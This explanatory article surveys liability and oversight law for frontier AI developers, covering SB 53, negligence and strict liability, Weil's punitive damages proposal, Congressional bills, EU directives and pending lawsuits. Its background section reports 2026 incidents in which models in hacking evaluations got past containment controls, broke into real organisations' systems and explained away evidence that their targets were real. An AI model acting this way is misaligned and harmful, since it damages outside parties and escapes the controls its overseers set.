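# Liability and oversight laws for frontier AI developers, and the agencies that carry them out

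## Background: who is regulated, and how law can hold them to account

Liability and oversight laws for frontier AI developers hold the companies that build the most capable AI models accountable for harm and risk. Most of these laws are recent. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits the act with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The European Union's AI Act covers the same companies. Ordinary accident law also applies to AI companies, as it does to railways and drug makers.

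### Developers and deployers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so US legislatures usually cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (additions and multiplications). The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. This kind of test is convenient because a developer knows its own count before it releases a model, but it is crude because a better training method can produce the same abilities with fewer operations.

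A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model. Training runs of this size cost so much that few companies attempt them. The American developers that recur in the events of 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, stresses that Chinese companies also build models near the frontier. Most of the laws also set a financial threshold. SB 53 puts its heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Even California has not settled exactly which companies the law should cover, and Ziosi et al. list this among the choices the state faces as it puts SB 53 into practice.

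A deployer is an organisation that uses a developer's model, such as a hospital that summarises records with it or a start-up that builds a tutoring service on it. The developer chooses the training data and built-in safeguards, while the deployer chooses the task and which files and accounts the model may access. One company often does both, as OpenAI does when it trains a model and offers it through ChatGPT. When a model causes damage while a deployer is using it, the law has to divide responsibility between the developer and the deployer, and much of the debate over liability is about how to divide it.

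Developers also use their models internally before any release, and SB 53 covers some of that use. According to an explainer by LawAI, a large developer that assesses the catastrophic risk from internal use must send a summary of its assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default.

### Paying afterwards, complying beforehand

The law has two basic ways to make a company careful. Liability makes it pay after harm happens, usually because an injured person sues. The prospect of paying is supposed to make the company take precautions without an official telling it which ones. Regulation imposes duties in advance, and an agency enforces them whether or not harm occurs.

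Liability for accidents comes in several kinds. Under negligence, a company pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, so the injured person has to show what a careful company would have done differently. Under product liability, a maker pays for harm caused by a defective product. The defect may be a fault in a single item, a fault in the design, or a missing warning. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it caused, however careful it was. American courts have long applied strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. A developer that took every precaution its peers recommend would probably win a negligence case but could still lose under strict liability.

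A legislature rarely writes every detail into a statute. It may give an agency the power of rulemaking, which means issuing binding rules that fill in the statute, normally after public comment. A company that breaks a duty may owe a civil penalty, a sum paid to the government without a criminal conviction. Unlike damages, which compensate a victim for a loss, a civil penalty can be imposed even when there is no victim. In the United States, federal law can also displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt a state's frontier AI statute and, if it chooses, the state's accident law as well.

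### When a model enters a stranger's system

An unusually good test of both tools is a case in which a developer sets a new model a hacking exercise against an invented company, and the model reaches the open internet and gets into a real organisation's computer system. The organisation does not know that a test is under way and has no contract with the developer, so there are no terms of service to determine who bears the loss. There is also no deployer to share the blame, and a law that covers only released products does not apply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported cases of this kind in 2026.

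The most serious incident began on 11 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models and datasets. They obtained limited private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging system. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and disclosed it before OpenAI did. It could tell that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but not which model the agent was using, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what that meant.

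OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during those runs. In the worst case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had built the test environment, which had a working internet connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic listed precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, such as checking every route to the internet before testing began, and this list would be useful to a claimant in a negligence suit.

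In September Anthropic added a fourth case, which its first search had missed, and said that a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as severe. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the model, but it now found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. If the only fault was an open connection, reasonable care means sealing the test environment, but if the model's own dispositions contributed, a court or an agency may also ask how the developer trained it and what it checked before the test.

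Google's three cases involved the same testing firm and the same security issues. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems and stopped once it identified them as real. Google confirmed this only on the day the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story or shortly afterwards, about seven weeks after Irregular says it told the affected labs.

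In another OpenAI case, an agent gained access to an Australian service that publishes Medicare statistics, and could read non-public files and write to an internal server, according to *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had found evidence that it reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay in notifying the government and to the use of a general email address to do so, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response.

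The dates show how long outsiders waited.

| Case | Access began | Developer learned of it | Affected party told | Public disclosure | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics | June | August | 10 September | 23 September | Forlini |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with one still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
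| Anthropic: fourth case | January | August or early September | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July, according to Irregular | No date given | 18 September | Sabin |

Anthropic took three days to send notices after finding its first three cases. Most of the delay in its cases came before anyone knew that anything had happened. In the Google and Australian cases, by contrast, weeks passed between discovery and disclosure.

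Other cases fit the pattern less closely. In one, the tester was a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 runs affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behaviour, such as submitting a form on a real website. Some of this behaviour occurred on US federal, state and local agencies' sites, and Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. OpenAI said on 25 September that its models had used two federal bodies' sites in unexpected ways, though they read only public information. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) adds that Transluce, an independent evaluator, traced a failed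 attempt to hack an Education Department site to agents that appeared to be OpenAI's.

Little in US frontier law governed the timing of any of this. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", but depending on its type, an incident qualifies only if it involves death or injury, a realised catastrophe or at least a material increase in catastrophic risk. LawAI concludes that the Hugging Face breach probably did not qualify. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since set voluntary disclosure targets of six business days for cases that are ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties follow a slower track, which would usually include a break-in at an unrelated company.

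### Shavell's four considerations

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, a 1984 article by the economist Steven Shavell, is the usual starting point for choosing between liability and regulation. Shavell asks which gives a company the better incentive to take care, and at what cost, and finds that the answer depends on four factors.

One factor is who knows more about the risk. If the company understands the danger and the cost of preventing it better than officials do, liability works better than regulation, because it lets the company choose the precautions, while an ill-informed regulator will demand too much or too little. Developers hold much of the expertise on frontier AI, as Ziosi and colleagues say, but they may still not know much about the risk. Anthropic conceded that its checks before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. A government can also narrow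 the gap if it pays for the staff and gets access to the models, as the British institute showed by running its own tests.

Whether the injurer can pay also matters. A company worth $10 billion that risks causing $100 billion of harm has only $10 billion to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful (lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem). Nothing disclosed about the 2026 intrusions suggests losses on that scale, and a large developer could presumably compensate a company whose database its model had entered. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, starts at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage, with no upper limit. Shavell's reasoning favours regulation for harm of that size.

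Liability also fails when the party that caused the harm is never sued. Victims may not know that they were harmed or who harmed them, or each may have lost too little to make a claim worthwhile. In the incidents, the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had detected nothing, and Hugging Face had detected a great deal but still could not name the developer. Transluce found further activity on government sites that it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI. Victims learned almost everything about who was responsible from the developers, which had reason to fear that telling them would invite claims. This is a reason for some regulation, but a duty to notify victims would be enough, because a victim who knows whom to sue can use the courts.

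The last consideration is running costs. Courts spend money only when someone sues, whereas an agency must pay its inspectors even in years when nothing goes wrong. An agency would have few frontier developers to watch, but each could still require a lot of work, judging by Anthropic's scan, which used Claude to examine the 9.2 million transcripts that a first pass had flagged. A lawsuit over the same events would need much of the same expertise, and the next case would need it again.

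Shavell concluded that knowledge and administrative costs generally favour liability, while inability to pay and escape from suit favour regulation, so society should often use both. Most people in the debate over frontier AI would keep both, but they disagree about which to rely on more and who should regulate.

### Five positions

One camp wants courts to make developers pay damages for the harm their models cause, in some proposals without proof of carelessness. A second would limit that liability, often through a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some claims if it meets stated conditions. A third supports disclosure laws such as SB 53, which require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and report serious incidents to state officials, who can seek penalties against developers that do not comply. A fourth wants a regulator that can inspect developers,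 fine them and block models it judges too dangerous. The last would have the government license private bodies, known as independent verification organisations, to assess whether a developer has reduced its risks enough.

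## The case for making developers pay for harm through the courts

The most developed argument for liability comes from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University and a senior fellow at LawAI. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host summarises Weil's view that liability may be the best tool for shaping developers' decisions. The argument starts from the premise that a developer knows more about its models than anyone else. It decides how long to test a model, which systems to connect it to and when to release it, and it holds logs that nobody outside can see. If it must pay for the harm that follows, it has a reason to look for dangers that no legislator has thought of, and to choose the precautions that prevent the most harm for the money. A company whose models prove harmless pays nothing, so people who disagree about how dangerous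 AI is can still accept the same rule.

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, backed a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation and argued that AI's norms are too new for courts to rely on existing tort law (the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence and product liability). Weil (2025) replied in *The Case for AI Liability* that a moratorium would remove accountability where it was starting to emerge. Frazier has a point, because a jury will struggle to say what a careful developer does when developers themselves have not settled it. But courts have usually worked out standards for new technologies one case at a time, and they cannot do that if nobody may sue.

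Liability also needs no new agency, which appeals to people who dislike regulation, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI czar David Sacks. Both argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, supports using liability but finds current law inadequate, and calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

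Finally, damages compensate victims, while civil penalties do not. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that, in fairness, the companies seeking vast revenues from AI should carry its risks instead of society. Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat who sponsors one of the main liability bills with Republican Senator Josh Hawley, said in a statement from Hawley's office that letting victims sue would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind".

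### A negligence claim, step by step

Suppose a model breaks out of a developer's hacking test and enters an outside organization's computer system, as happened several times in 2026, and the organization sues for negligence. The organization has to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law awards damages for that kind of harm.

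Duty is straightforward when the harm is physical. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a RAND primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, concludes that AI developers, like everyone else, owe a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property, even if no safety statute applies. Developers owe this duty even to strangers with whom they have no contract. However, American courts are much less willing to recognise a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, and an intrusion mostly leaves the victim paying for staff time, outside investigators and new credentials. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that the law has not yet settled whether a developer must secure its models against helping to cause harm.

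To prove breach, the claimant names a precaution that the developer left out. Judges often assess the omission with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Judge Learned Hand wrote that a careful person takes a precaution when its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If checking every network route before a test costs $50,000 in engineers' time, and skipping the check creates a 1 in 100 chance of a $20 million loss, the expected loss is $200,000. That is four times the cost of the check, so skipping it is negligent.

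A claimant could make a fairly good case for breach on the 2026 facts, using Anthropic's own list of precautions or the warning signs that an OpenAI team saw weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Hawley called OpenAI's test, and its reported failure to act on what it found, "reckless", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A developer might answer that its competitors ran their tests the same way. That would help its defense but not settle the matter, because in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios even though most of the industry did not carry them either.

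Breach is much harder to prove if the fault lies in the model's dispositions. The claimant then has to show that a better way of training or checking the model was available, and there may not have been one. A developer that took every known precaution wins, even if its model caused the harm.

To prove causation, the claimant must first show that the harm would not have happened without the breach of duty, which is easy if a sealed network would have contained the model. The claimant must also show that the harm was a foreseeable result of the carelessness. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, warns that opaque models and their unpredictable failures can make both parts harder to prove. Foreseeability is less of a problem here, because a company that tells a model to hack can foresee that it may hack the wrong target. The developer could also blame the outside firm that built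 the test environment, or the victim's own weak security, but in most states that would divide the damages rather than defeat the claim.

A developer might also argue that the model made its own decision to carry on. The Future of Life Institute's *Product liability model bill one pager* (2026), which offers legislators a template, would rule out that defence. Some scholars would instead treat the model like an employee, whose employer pays for wrongs committed at work. But the Institute for Law and AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable this way only when the employee has committed a tort, and that current law gives an AI system no duties to breach.

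The actual cases look weakest on damage. A few hundred rows of exposed data may be embarrassing and expensive to investigate, but courts often refuse compensation if nobody has misused the data. A claim over a wrecked database or a hospital shutdown would be far stronger. Suing over small, scattered losses can cost more than the award. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares liability with two alternatives, immunity and no-fault compensation, and suggests looking into combinations of them.

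A lawsuit can reveal facts even if it ends in settlement, because American courts let each side demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath before trial, a stage called discovery. A victim that could not tell whose model had attacked it would still have to identify the developer before reaching discovery.

### What product liability and strict liability change

Product liability focuses on the condition of the product rather than the developer's conduct. In design disputes the difference is often small, because many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which takes much the same evidence as a negligence case. Product liability can still help the claimant, because in some circumstances a court can infer a defect from the accident itself, without proof of exactly what went wrong inside the product.

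Product liability fits the escaped test model badly because it normally applies to things a company has sold or distributed, and a model in an internal evaluation has been neither sold nor distributed. If the cause was an open internet connection, the defect was in the laboratory, not the model. Product liability fits better once a model is on the market. If a customer's agent strays from its task and deletes a stranger's files, the stranger can sue the model's maker, just as a pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes can sue the carmaker.

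Under strict liability, the stranger in the example would still have to prove causation and damage, but not carelessness. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developing frontier AI belongs in the same legal category as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which are uncommon activities that can create large risks for others even when done carefully.

Switching from negligence to strict liability matters most when nobody yet knows which precautions work. A developer has little reason to invent a new safety technique under negligence, since no court will blame it for failing to use something that did not exist. Strict liability makes the developer pay for accidents anyway, so it gains from inventing a technique that prevents them. It also has a reason to ask whether a particularly dangerous test is worth running, a question that courts rarely take up in negligence cases.

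It is uncertain whether judges would agree with Weil. They have kept the category of abnormally dangerous activities small, and one of their tests is whether the activity is in common use. Very few companies train frontier models but many people use them, so the answer may depend on whether a court treats training or use as the activity. A legislature could settle the question by statute.

### When the loss is larger than the company

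Hand's formula also shows where liability stops working. Suppose a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion loss, and a precaution costing $200 million a year would remove the risk. The expected loss is $500 million a year, so the precaution would leave society $300 million a year better off, and the developer ought to take it.

But a developer that can pay at most $50 billion before it goes bankrupt has an expected loss of only $50 billion divided by 1,000, or $50 million. Spending $200 million to avoid that loss would leave its shareholders $150 million worse off, so a company that follows its financial interest will not do it. The same is true of any precaution that costs between $50 million and $500 million. Damages alone would give the developer a financial reason to spend the $200 million only if it could pay more than $200 billion.

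Strict liability does not solve this problem and can make it slightly worse, as Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $40 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it cuts the company's expected payment from $50 million to $25 million, a saving smaller than the precaution's cost. Under negligence, if a court would accept the precaution as reasonable care, a company that takes it owes nothing after an accident. The company then saves the full $50 million, which is more than the precaution costs. Negligence has this advantage only if the court can tell which precautions were reasonable, which is in doubt for frontier models.

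In a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI that discusses Weil's own paper on catastrophic risk, Weil agrees that existing tort law does too little to deter very large harms but rejects the conclusion that tort law cannot address them. Weil argues that liability suits the harms people expect from AI because they will be fairly concentrated and fairly traceable to particular systems and companies.

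### Weil's remedy: punitive damages in smaller cases

Weil's main remedy, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is to make developers pay, before any catastrophe, the damages they could not pay after one. Courts sometimes add punitive damages to compensation, to punish the defendant and deter others. Weil would have courts award them when a model causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for, if the case shows that the developer also risked a disaster it could not pay for.

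In the example, the developer ignores $450 million of expected loss a year, the difference between society's $500 million and its own $50 million. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a smaller accident that does $20 million of damage. To make the developer account for the $450 million it ignores, a court would add $4.5 billion to the compensation for the smaller accident, because a tenth of $4.5 billion is $450 million.

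| Expected yearly cost to the developer | Ordinary damages | With Weil's punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (1 in 1,000; pays at most $50 billion) | $50 million | $50 million |
| Compensation for smaller accident (1 in 10; $20 million) | $2 million | $2 million |
| Punitive award for smaller accident (1 in 10; $4.5 billion) | None | $450 million |
| Total | $52 million | $502 million |

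If the $200 million precaution prevents both kinds of accident, the developer now takes it. The award is also less than a tenth of what the developer can pay. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024), a report on AI and the American insurance market, likewise recommends expanding punitive damages to address uninsurable catastrophic risks.

One weakness is that the disaster may come before any smaller accident, leaving courts no earlier case in which to charge the developer for it. Courts would also have to estimate the risk of something that has never happened. If the true yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, the right award falls from $4.5 billion to $450 million, and it is hard to see how a jury would choose between those figures when expert witnesses would disagree by more than a factor of ten.

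Developers might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. A $5 million filter that did this would save the developer about $452 million a year. Weil proposes larger awards where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk, which is sensible but requires the court to estimate one more quantity.

Current law is a further obstacle, because most states reserve punitive damages for malice, recklessness or something close to it, and Weil would allow them without any of these. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution, and the award in the example is 225 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. A statute that set out Weil's formula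 would at least give companies fair warning, which is one of the Court's concerns. The 2007 ruling may not apply, since Weil's award is based on risk rather than on injuries to other people, but few legislators would want a catastrophic risk policy to depend on that distinction.

The remedy also gives companies a stronger motive to keep quiet about break-ins. A company that expects to pay $4.5 billion over a $20 million accident has a strong reason not to tell the victim, and to settle privately if the victim finds out. Weil's proposal would therefore work much better alongside a legal duty to report incidents, which someone would have to enforce.

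*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the policy analyst Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, raises a more general doubt. Ball grants that the advocates of liability are mostly sincere and have a point, but compares them to earlier generations of tort reformers, who also believed they were doing good.

### Four proposals in Congress

Several bills in Congress would change who can win such cases. Durbin and Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. On 30 September 2026, Hawley used a Senate hearing to promote a bill on attacks by AI agents, a position at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator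 Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have since introduced that bill.

Both House proposals are discussion drafts, which sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). On 2 December, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released the text of the SAFE AI Act, which is mainly a plan for a regulator. It would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

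| Proposal | Who benefits or may sue | Who pays | What triggers liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general, the US Attorney General | Developers; deployers in some cases | Careless design or warnings, a broken express warranty, or a dangerous defect |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Victims of hacking, and prosecutors | Developers and operators of agents | A hacking incident |
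| CLAIM Act draft | Third parties that an agent harms | Developers | Harm that the developer's agent causes |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Third parties | Developers | An unintended action by the model against a third party |

The AI LEAD Act is the most detailed of these on what a claimant must prove, and it offers four grounds for liability. The first two are that the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system, or in giving instructions and warnings. The third is that the system did not live up to an express warranty, meaning a definite promise about it. The fourth is that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way, in which case the developer is strictly liable even if it "exercised all possible care".

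Several provisions address difficulties specific to AI. "Design" covers the choice of training data, testing and fine-tuning, and any "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear", so a developer could not easily argue that a surprising ability was not part of its design. A claimant making a design claim normally has to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. A court may also infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened, which would help a claimant who can show what a model did but not why.

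The Act also links liability to regulation. A system that violates an applicable safety statute is defective with respect to the risks the statute addresses, while compliance counts in the developer's favour but doesn't guarantee that it wins. One such statute would be the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). If both bills passed, a claimant hurt by a model that its developer could not shut down would need to prove little more to show that the model was defective.

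Under the AI LEAD Act, deployers would take on a developer's liability only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss them from the case if the developer was present and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or out of the court's reach, the victim could collect from the deployer, which could then try to recover the money from the developer. Developers could not use contracts to waive rights or unreasonably limit their liability. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, and states could keep or pass stronger protections. The Act would also cover harm that occurred before its enactment if the suit was filed afterwards, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement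 in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

Even so, the organisation in the hacking example might get little from the Act. The Act counts financial and reputational injury as harm, which removes the biggest obstacle to a negligence claim. But its tests for a design defect and for strict liability apply to the system as it was "at the time of sale or distribution", and the escaped model was never sold. The section on who may sue lists individuals and attorneys general but not companies, although the Act elsewhere defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation. Durbin and Hawley wrote it with other victims in mind, and its findings refer to teenagers who died after using chatbots.

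The 2026 proposals come closer to the example because they focus on what an agent did to an outsider, who need not be anyone's customer. The Hawley–Murphy bill also addresses a gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. That law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation and lets some victims sue them, but a developer whose model breaks in during a test usually did not intend it to. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, the senators behind the push want both makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability.

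The House drafts would go further if claimants did not also have to show fault. If a developer is liable for any unintended action that hurts a third party, however careful the developer was, Congress would have accepted much of Weil's case for strict liability. Neither rule would change how much a bankrupt company can pay.

Not every proposal of this type comes from critics of the White House. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would give both developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's briefing *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

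### Europe's two directives

The European Union adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which replaces one from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

Only individuals can claim, not companies. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data, but not for property or data used only for professional purposes. Claims are mainly against the manufacturer. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, so a developer may be liable for a product that another company built on its model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative instead.

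Liability is strict, meaning the victim need not show carelessness, but the victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release.

The directive's important changes for AI concern proof. In much of Europe, claimants have no equivalent of American discovery. Under the directive, a claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in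 ordinary use.

The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulty proving it after disclosure, for example because the product is technically complex. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also usually defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. So a developer could still escape liability for an unforeseeable flaw, the case in which Weil most wants it to pay.

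The hacked organisation cannot claim compensation under the directive, because it is not a natural person, its data was for professional use, and the developer had not placed the test model on the market. The organisation would have to sue under the applicable member state's negligence law.

The European Commission proposed a second measure for claims like that in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules made the proposal unnecessary. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament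 in charge of it, objected to the withdrawal and blamed lobbying. Victims whom the product rules do not cover therefore depend on the national laws of the 27 member states, including any help those laws give them with evidence.

### The suits now in court

The leading American ruling on whether AI is a product came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas and expressions in the conversations. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as a sign that courts are beginning to apply product liability to AI.

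The judge also allowed a claim against Google on the theory that it had supplied a component, the underlying model. This part of the decision may matter more to frontier developers, because it could extend their liability to apps that other companies build. But the decision came from one trial judge at an early stage of the case, and no other court has to follow it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review it.

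OpenAI faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. In one of the first, filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, accused the company of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility and pointed to its terms of use, which the teenager had broken. Causation will probably be the hardest issue in these cases, because a jury has to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in a troubled person's life.

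Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). An attorney general can sue over many small harms that no single victim would find worth a lawsuit. A claim that a company misled the public also does not depend on whether a model legally counts as a product.

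In the most ambitious suit, nonprofits including Public Citizen seek to prevent harm by blocking further development of the most advanced models. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), in Claims Journal, reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

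California law lets private plaintiffs sue over unfair practices only if they have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled that an organisation could meet that test with the staff time it had spent countering a practice, so the nonprofits may have standing to sue. An order to stop may be harder to win, because a judge with no technical staff would have to decide which models are too dangerous to build and then supervise five of the largest technology companies. The usual argument for liability is that the prospect of paying damages lets courts leave such decisions to developers.

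## The case for limiting developers' liability

Opponents of wider liability argue that courts are poorly suited to deciding how to build a general-purpose model, and that the threat of large awards would keep useful models off the market. A developer sells the same model to hospitals, banks and schoolchildren and cannot foresee everything they will do with it. If it has to pay whenever one of them causes harm, it is in effect insuring millions of people it doesn't know against the harm they cause.

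One argument for limiting liability is that developers receive only part of the benefit their models create, so making them pay for all the damage can discourage them from releasing useful models. Suppose a model is worth $2 billion a year to society, its developer keeps $100 million of that as profit, and users will probably do $300 million of damage a year with it. Releasing the model leaves society $1.7 billion a year better off. But a developer that had to pay for all the damage would lose $200 million a year, so it would not release the model.

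The problem is worst for developers of open-weight models, who publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Unlike a company that sells access, they have no price they can raise to cover expected lawsuits, and they cannot recall copies to cut off a dangerous user or fix a fault. Somebody else may also have removed the safeguards before the harm occurred. Broad liability would therefore push developers towards closed models, and researchers and small companies would lose models that they can inspect and run cheaply.

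This is a strong objection to strict liability for every misuse, but a weaker one to negligence, which spares careful developers. Courts often decline to hold a supplier liable for a crime it had no reason to expect. A developer that cannot recall a model also has more reason to test it before release. According to *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026), Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which favours regulation, told an Illinois Senate hearing in April 2026 that at least three leading developers had disclosed that their models may give novices meaningful help in building biological weapons. If a developer does not know whether its open weights would give such help, a delay in releasing them is a good result.

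Defending a lawsuit also costs money, even when the defendant wins, so a start-up may have to settle a weak claim that Google could afford to fight. This matters less for frontier developers, which are mostly rich, than for the smaller companies that build on their models.

In a design case, a jury has to decide whether a different way of training would have prevented the harm, with help from each side's paid experts and perhaps years after the developer replaced the model. A jury in another state may decide the opposite. Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association told the Illinois hearing that product rules do not suit a technology that keeps changing and responds to whatever people type. Abbate also argued that liability for the ideas an AI produces would violate the First Amendment.

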